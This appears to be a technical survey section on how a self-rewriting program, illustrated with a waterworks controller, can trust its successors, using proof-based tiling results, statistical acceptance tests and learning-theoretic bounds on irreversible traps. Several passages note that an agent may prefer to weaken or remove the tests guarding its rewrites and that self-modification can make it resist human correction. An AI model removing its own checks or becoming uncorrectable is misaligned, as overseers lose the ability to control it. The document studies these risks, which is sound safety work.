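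The theorem means that a predecessor cannot give one general proof that its successor is trustworthy, even if the successor's proofs are limited to $k$ symbols. Let $p[k]$ be "adding $k$ liters of chlorine is safe", which is false for every large $k$. If a theory proved that all $k$-symbol proofs of such claims are trustworthy, it would also prove the claims. A consistent theory can still prove trustworthiness for each $k$ separately, but the proofs must get longer as $k$ grows.

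The same theorem also applies when finding a proof of a statement makes the statement true. Suppose each of two identical pump controllers opens its valve only if it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the other will open. If $p[k]$ is "the controller opens its valve when it faces its copy", the theorem's premise holds with $f(k)=k$, so for large $k$ both controllers find the proof and open. By the same reasoning, if each controller instead opens *unless* it finds a proof that the other will stay shut, both stay shut. The first result can be surprising because each search seems to wait for the other. When Critch and colleagues put a version of the first problem to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both searches would fail. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that unlimited computing power is not the cause of such behavior.

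Searching through all strings in alphabetical order would take exponential time to find the proof. But the theorem does not depend on the search order, so a controller that tries the right proof first could stop almost immediately.

### Trust for an unspecified number of handovers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents includes a method that limits the number of handovers instead of the length of proofs. Benja Fallenstein had proposed the idea, called *parametric polymorphism*, in the post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. It adds a constant $\kappa$ to PA, with no definition except that it is a whole number. The resulting theory $T_\kappa$ has an axiom for every formula $\varphi$:

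$$\kappa>0\ \to\ \big(\Box\varphi\to\varphi[\kappa-1]\big).$$

Here $\Box$ means "$T_\kappa$ proves", and $\varphi[\kappa-1]$ is $\varphi$ with $\kappa-1$ in place of $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0, the axioms hold trivially. If they hold when $\kappa$ is 5, then everything $T_\kappa$ proves is true when $\kappa$ is 5, which is what the axioms require when $\kappa$ is 6. So the theory is sound whatever whole number $\kappa$ stands for.

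Suppose the waterworks program installs a successor only if $T_\kappa$ proves that the successor is safe for $\kappa$ steps, where each step is a handover. An exact copy of the program follows the same rule, so anything it installs has been proved safe for $\kappa$ steps. If $\kappa$ is positive, that proof implies that the installed successor really is safe for $\kappa-1$ steps. The copy's own handover adds one step, so the copy is safe for $\kappa$ steps. The program can carry out this argument in $T_\kappa$, so it accepts the copy, which uses an equally strong theory. The argument does not depend on how many proofs the program examines.

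Reasoning from outside the program, we can let $\kappa$ be 10, or a million, and conclude that any finite number of handovers is safe. The program itself must allow for $\kappa$ being 0, so it cannot prove that even the first successor the copy installs will be safe. If another option were provably safe for 1,000 handovers, the program could not show that the copy was as good.

Adding the axiom $\kappa>0$ would make the theory inconsistent. The new theory proves $\kappa>0$, so by its own trust axiom it proves $\kappa-1>0$, or $\kappa>1$, and in the same way $\kappa>2$ and so on. It can also prove that it proves $\kappa>m$ for every whole number $m$. Applying the trust axiom to all of these statements at once shows that $\kappa-1$ exceeds every whole number, including itself. The program therefore has to leave the number of handovers it trusts unspecified and state its goal in terms of a number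 that corresponds to nothing in the waterworks.

### Payor's rule and the length of its proofs

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) returns to the program that must accept chocolate and choose successors. In the original rule, the program accepts Y if it proves that every chain of successors starting with Y takes the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, it then rejects its own copy. Payor replaces this condition with a predicate $G$:

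$$G(Y)\ \leftrightarrow\ Y\text{ takes chocolate, and for every }Z\text{ that }Y\text{ accepts, }\Box G(Z).$$

The new program takes chocolate and accepts $Y$ when it proves $G(Y)$. For a copy, the second part of $G$ becomes "if $\Box G(Z)$, then $\Box G(Z)$", which is trivially true, so the program accepts its copy. It also accepts the original program and every successor that the original would accept. It does not accept a program that accepts $Z$ after proving only that a proof of $G(Z)$ exists, because it cannot infer $\Box G(Z)$ from $\Box\Box G(Z)$.

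Payor notes that the idea is at least 13 years old. After substitution, his rule is the same as the one in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* that lets a program accept its copy. One commenter objected that many predicates might satisfy the definition of $G$, so programs using different ones would not trust each other. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that Löb's theorem makes all such predicates provably equivalent.

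The post discusses proof length but proves no bound. Payor thinks the original rule fails because one proof of fixed length has to show that later proofs of any length can be trusted. The new rule requires only that a proof of some length will exist whenever a new successor appears. Payor also suggests that a better theory would track proof lengths, and that this change would follow from it.

We can add a limit to the rule directly. Let the program $X_k$ accept Y when it finds a proof of $G_k(Y)$ with at most $k$ symbols, where $G_k$ is $G$ with the same limit on its proofs. The proof that a copy passes is still trivial and grows only with the number of digits in $k$, so $X_k$ accepts its copy once $k$ is moderately large. It also accepts a successor that applies the same test with a shorter limit. But it rejects a successor that searches up to $2k$ symbols if, for some program, the shortest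 proof of $G_k$ is between $k$ and $2k$ symbols long. Such programs exist when $k$ is large, for example among simple programs with code slightly longer than $k$ symbols. The engineer's rewrite, which looks further ahead, could fail for this reason.

With the limit, PA can also prove safety directly, which it cannot do for the unlimited rule. For a fixed $k$, PA can use a partial truth definition to show that every program accepted by $X_k$ satisfies $G_k$, and then extend this result along any chain of successors one handover at a time. The length of this proof is polynomial in $k$, and it must be at least about $k^\varepsilon$ symbols because the proof implies that PA has no contradiction of slightly less than $k$ symbols. The engineer can therefore prove $X_k$ safe before installing it if there is time to write a long enough proof.

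## Accepting a successor on finite evidence

If nobody has time to prove the rewrite safe, the waterworks program can test it. It can run the rewrite and its current code on the same simulated floods and install the rewrite only if it does clearly better. This test gives a numerical error bound on the day of the decision. The program has to score the results of the rewrite's valve settings, but it doesn't have to predict the settings. Each simulated flood has a fixed outcome, and the only randomness is in which floods the program draws.

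### How many trials a change needs

Let a version's score on a flood be the share of hours during which it keeps chlorine under the limit. A *paired trial* runs both versions on one flood and subtracts the current code's score from the rewrite's, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Let $\mu$ be the average difference over all the floods the program might draw, and $\bar X_n$ the average over $n$ independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can raise the observed average:

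$$P(\bar X_n-\mu\ge t)\ \le\ e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

(For values in a range of width $w$, the exponent is $-2nt^2/w^2$, and here $w=2$.) Suppose the program accepts the rewrite when the observed average is at least $t$. If the rewrite is no better than the current code, $\mu$ is at most 0, so the program accepts it with probability at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. To keep this probability at or below $\alpha$, it needs

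$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{t^2}\,\ln\frac1\alpha .$$

With a margin of $t=0.05$, that is $800\ln(1/\alpha)$ trials.

The engineer may propose many rewrites. If the program allowed an error of 0.005 each time, it could expect to accept one of every 200 worthless proposals. Instead, it can set a total risk of 0.01 for all future proposals and spend half of what remains on each one, so that $\alpha$ is 0.005 for the first, 0.0025 for the second and so on. The first proposal then needs 4,239 trials and the twentieth 14,775. Each halving of the risk adds only about 555 trials, but these additions mount up. The weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which also improved the bounds for LIA's traders, spend the same total more slowly:

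| Proposal | Trials if the risk halves each time | Trials if the $k$th risk is $0.01/(k(k+1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,239 | 4,239 |
| 2 | 4,794 | 5,118 |
| 20 | 14,775 | 8,517 |
| 100 | 59,136 | 11,061 |

If each paired trial takes a day, testing the first proposal takes more than 11 years. After 400 trials, the program could accept a rewrite at the same risk only if the rewrite's average gain in those trials were at least 0.163.

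These numbers protect the program from bad rewrites but don't ensure that good ones pass. A rewrite with a true gain of exactly 0.05 passes the first test only about half the time. With 4,239 trials, a true gain of about 0.083 is enough for a 90% chance of passing.

### A Gödel machine without proofs

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so is more useful than continuing as it is, including its search for proofs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. Their method, SGM, sets an error level $\alpha_k$ for the $k$th test before seeing any of its data. Let $H_k$ be the event that the $k$th candidate is no better than the current version, and $A_k$ the event that it passes. Suppose that, whatever happened earlier, a candidate that is no better passes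 with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and that the levels add up to at most $\delta$. Then

$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k\ge1}(H_k\cap A_k)\Big)\ \le\ \delta .$$

The proof adds up the error probabilities of the tests. The designer limits these in advance so that they total at most $\delta$, whereas the errors along a chain of trusted decisions could add up to any amount. The tests need not be independent, and earlier results may influence which candidates come next. As long as the scoring rule and the source of test cases stay the same, the true average score never falls, with probability at least $1-\delta$, though a program that rejects every candidate also meets this guarantee.

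The program must fix the candidate before drawing the trials and count failed tests against the budget. It also can't extend a failed Hoeffding test until the average looks good. Wu and colleagues describe a test based on betting that lets the program check after every trial. The program starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it by $1+\lambda X$ after each trial, where $X$ is the score difference and $\lambda$ is a fraction chosen in advance. If the rewrite is no better, this wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.005$, the program accepts at 200 dollars. If $\lambda=0.5$ and the rewrite gains exactly 0.10 in every trial, the program accepts after 109 trials, while the Hoeffding test needs 1,060.

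Wu and colleagues tested changes to a numerical integration routine in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A rule that accepted any candidate with a better score on eight tasks accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of runs. SGM accepted none, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the simpler rule, but it used 8.9 times as many trials. Separate tests at the 5% level, with no overall error budget, also made no mistakes and used slightly fewer trials than SGM. In simulations with artificial scores, SGM made a mistake in at most 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the separate tests. Nearly all the mistakes it avoided were changes with no effect, and it ended with lower scores because it rejected more useful changes.

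They also ran a short learning loop with an image classifier. The first candidate raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 paired draws, and the program adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the program kept the current version.

A limited budget eventually slows change. If the program can run at most 20,000 trials per proposal at a margin of 0.05, the halving schedule runs out after 29 proposals, while the slower schedule lasts for almost 27,000. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from a single test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of accepted changes is finite under any such budget.

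### Tolerating a share of mistakes

A designer can use less strict tests by limiting the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) defines the *false evolution rate* as the expected proportion of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Its method, TRUST, keeps this rate below a chosen level $q$ and relaxes its tests as it accepts more changes. With $q=0.05$ and 20 rounds, the default rule allows an error of 0.0025 in the first test and 0.025 after nine acceptances. A language model can shift more of this error budget to promising candidates.

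Gao and colleagues applied TRUST to AI agents that revised their own prompts, tools and other supporting software for question answering and programming. Under a rule that accepted any revision with a higher validation score, an average of 45.59% of accepted revisions made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The largest drop in performance averaged 4.96 percentage points under that rule and 0.05 under TRUST.

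TRUST can reuse test cases, but its guarantee then assumes that reuse inflates a bad candidate's score by no more than a correction the designer chose. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ also allows slow decline. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, twenty accepted changes that each lower the score by 0.04 would lower it by 0.80 in total, yet none would count as a false change. In 2021, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this kind of drift, called *bio-creep*, in updates to medical software.

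### What a good test result leaves out

These bounds apply to the cases that the program draws. They carry over to later floods only if those resemble the test floods, and the rewrite may make them differ. For example, if it keeps the tanks lower than the current code does, real floods may arrive when the plant is in a state that the simulator never started from.

The score also has to reflect how dangerous each excess is. The share of hours under the limit counts a slight excess and a poisonous dose equally, so a rewrite could raise its score by 0.06 by replacing many slight excesses with one hour at a lethal dose.

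Even a well-chosen score can miss rare disasters. Suppose the rewrite poisons the supply in one flood out of 10,000. The probability that the 4,239 trials would include no such flood is 0.65. If one did appear, it would lower the observed average by less than 0.0005, so the rewrite could still pass. To show at the 0.005 level that disasters are rarer than one in 10,000, the program would need about 53,000 trials without a disaster. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

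They also require a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. This layer holds the scoring code and the record of the error budget, and it controls access to the test data. The acceptance rule therefore persists because the designer has prevented candidates from changing it. A tiling theorem would have to show that the agent itself doesn't prefer to remove the rule.

### Improvements that make learning harder

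A change can raise the program's current score and still make it a worse learner. Suppose part of the program uses a polynomial to predict from one sensor reading whether a flood will break the limit, and the program can raise the polynomial's degree. Each increase lets the polynomial fit the recorded floods at least as well as before. At degree 399, it can perfectly fit any record of 400 floods with different readings, even if the outcomes are random, so a perfect fit would give no reason to trust its prediction for flood 401.

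Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this conflict the *utility-learning tension*. They measure a family of predictors by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. The agent keeps a learning guarantee for every source of independent data if and only if the family of all predictors that its own changes could ever make available has a finite VC dimension. Before making each change, their model agent proves that the change raises its immediate utility, but those proofs do not keep the dimension finite. In their explicit examples of failure, the agent's utility includes a bonus for greater capacity.

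Their remedy is to accept a change only if it meets two conditions. The new predictor must come from a family whose VC dimension has a fixed limit, and its error on a separate validation set must be lower than the current predictor's by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ bounds the gap between observed and true error for every predictor in the family at once. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, so a program that starts with an error rate of 0.30 can accept at most six changes if $\tau$ is 0.05.

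Because $\varepsilon_V$ covers the whole family, the program can reuse its validation data for any number of changes. For example, a predictor with 1,000 on-off settings has $2^{1000}$ versions. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 559,000 floods are enough to estimate every version's error rate to within 0.025, with 99% confidence. Twenty separate tests on the halving schedule take only about 190,000 trials in total, but each further proposal requires more.

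Wang and colleagues note that an agent may have a reason to weaken these tests, so the tests need protection too. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to human oversight. People can no longer correct an agent through feedback if self-modification makes it resistant to further updates, or so flexible that it no longer generalizes from a limited number of corrections.

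### When a mistake is final

The program can discard a bad rewrite and start again in a simulator, but on the real pumps a rewrite might delete the backup of the old code or contaminate the reservoir. One fatal choice in 10,000 rounds adds only 0.0001 to an average error rate, so the guarantees about average error for experts and for repeated decisions don't protect the program from such a choice. The program also can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, for the reason Demski and colleagues gave when they limited what a patch may alter. The same is true of a change that sets off an endless chain of further changes.

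Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a *trap* if reaching it makes the agent's total loss grow in proportion to time, whatever it does afterwards. In her example, the agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action $a$, but once it takes action $b$, it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent must choose its first action, which may trap it, before it has any evidence about which environment it is in. If it starts with $b$ with probability $p$, its expected loss is at least a share $p$ of all future reward in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. Whatever algorithm it uses, its expected loss is therefore at least half of all future reward in one of the two.

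Exploration increases the risk of falling into the trap. Suppose the program already prefers the safe one of two actions but picks an action at random on 1% of days. Its chance of avoiding the trap for 400 days is $0.995^{400}$, or about 13%. Some theories avoid the problem by defining regret relative to the best policy from whatever state the agent has reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this definition an agent counts as successful after falling into a trap, since no later choice could improve its situation.

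### Consulting an adviser

In Kosoy's setting, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser is trustworthy if, in every state, it avoids traps (actions that destroy long-term value) and takes a best long-term action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. It can otherwise be mediocre, so in a world without traps, an adviser that chooses at random would qualify.

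The agent begins with $N$ hypotheses, one of them true, about how the world and the adviser behave. Each describes a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, with finitely many states and actions. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each block of rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it.
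2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it lets the adviser act and updates its beliefs on what it sees.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a set threshold.

Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds matter. Let regret be the expected shortfall from the best policy's total discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that under each hypothesis

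$$\text{regret}\ <\ C\Big(N^6\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\big)(\bar{\mathfrak t}+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ is roughly the number of rounds' worth of reward that a recoverable mistake can cost. The theorem states only that some constant $C$ exists. Because the comparison is with the best policy from the start, the bound limits fatal mistakes as well. If an early trap would cost half of all future reward, a regret of 0.05 means that the agent falls into one with probability at most 0.10.

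With $C=1$, two actions, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\bar{\mathfrak t}=9$ and two hypotheses, the regret bound falls to 0.05 at a horizon of about 850 million rounds, or 27 years at one decision a second. With ten hypotheses, the required horizon is 1.4 million years. Halving this bound requires a horizon 16 times as long. The agent seldom needs help, since the bound on the number of consultations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon. In the two-hypothesis example, it consults the adviser at most about 47,000 times, with probability at least 0.90.

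The designer has to choose the horizon in advance because the algorithm's settings depend on it. The bound covers the agent's whole discounted future, but it does not limit the error of a single decision, such as one on day 400, unless that decision has large long-term effects.

### Treating a rewrite as a possible trap

One can apply Kosoy's theorem to self-modification, for which it has no separate rule, by including "install this rewrite" among the actions and treating a bad rewrite as a trap. The program would leave the choice to the engineer until it knew that, under every remaining hypothesis, the engineer might install the rewrite. It could learn this without trying the rewrite.

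This moves the problem of trust to the engineer. The theorem assumes that the engineer never installs a rewrite with disastrous long-term effects, even in states of the plant that only the program's earlier changes could have produced. It also assumes the hypotheses cover what happens after a rewrite takes over, including any further rewrites it would install. Choosing among many rewrites also lengthens the horizon. If there are a million candidates and the engineer picks the best with probability one in a million, the term $1/\epsilon+|\mathcal A|$ rises from 12 to about two million, and the horizon grows from 27 years to about 4.5 million years.

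Plaut and colleagues remove the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent transfers what it learns from a mentor to similar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, its average regret and its rate of asking both tend to zero. It aims only to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better than a safe but mediocre adviser. Plaut and colleagues' bound on total regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.05 only after 160,000 rounds with one dimension and after more than $10^{28}$ with ten.

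Some such assumptions are unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that any algorithm whose rate of asking for help tends to zero is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always prevent one. If the mentor's possible policies are simple enough by a formal measure, both the agent's *total* regret and its rate of asking can tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

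An agent without a mentor can sometimes protect itself by declining to act. The waterworks program could do this by keeping its current code, if that remains safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives an algorithm that can decline to act and whose average regret tends to zero when cases arrive independently from one source. But if every case is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot explore safely, and no algorithm can make its average regret tend to zero.

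Kosoy's research agenda, *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, still lists traps as an open problem. When traps are possible, finding the best plan can be computationally intractable even with a few simple hypotheses and few states. One proposed direction is to study agents that can run programs and learn from their outputs before acting in the world. This assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm. At the waterworks, simulated floods would meet that condition if the simulator were not connected to the real valves.
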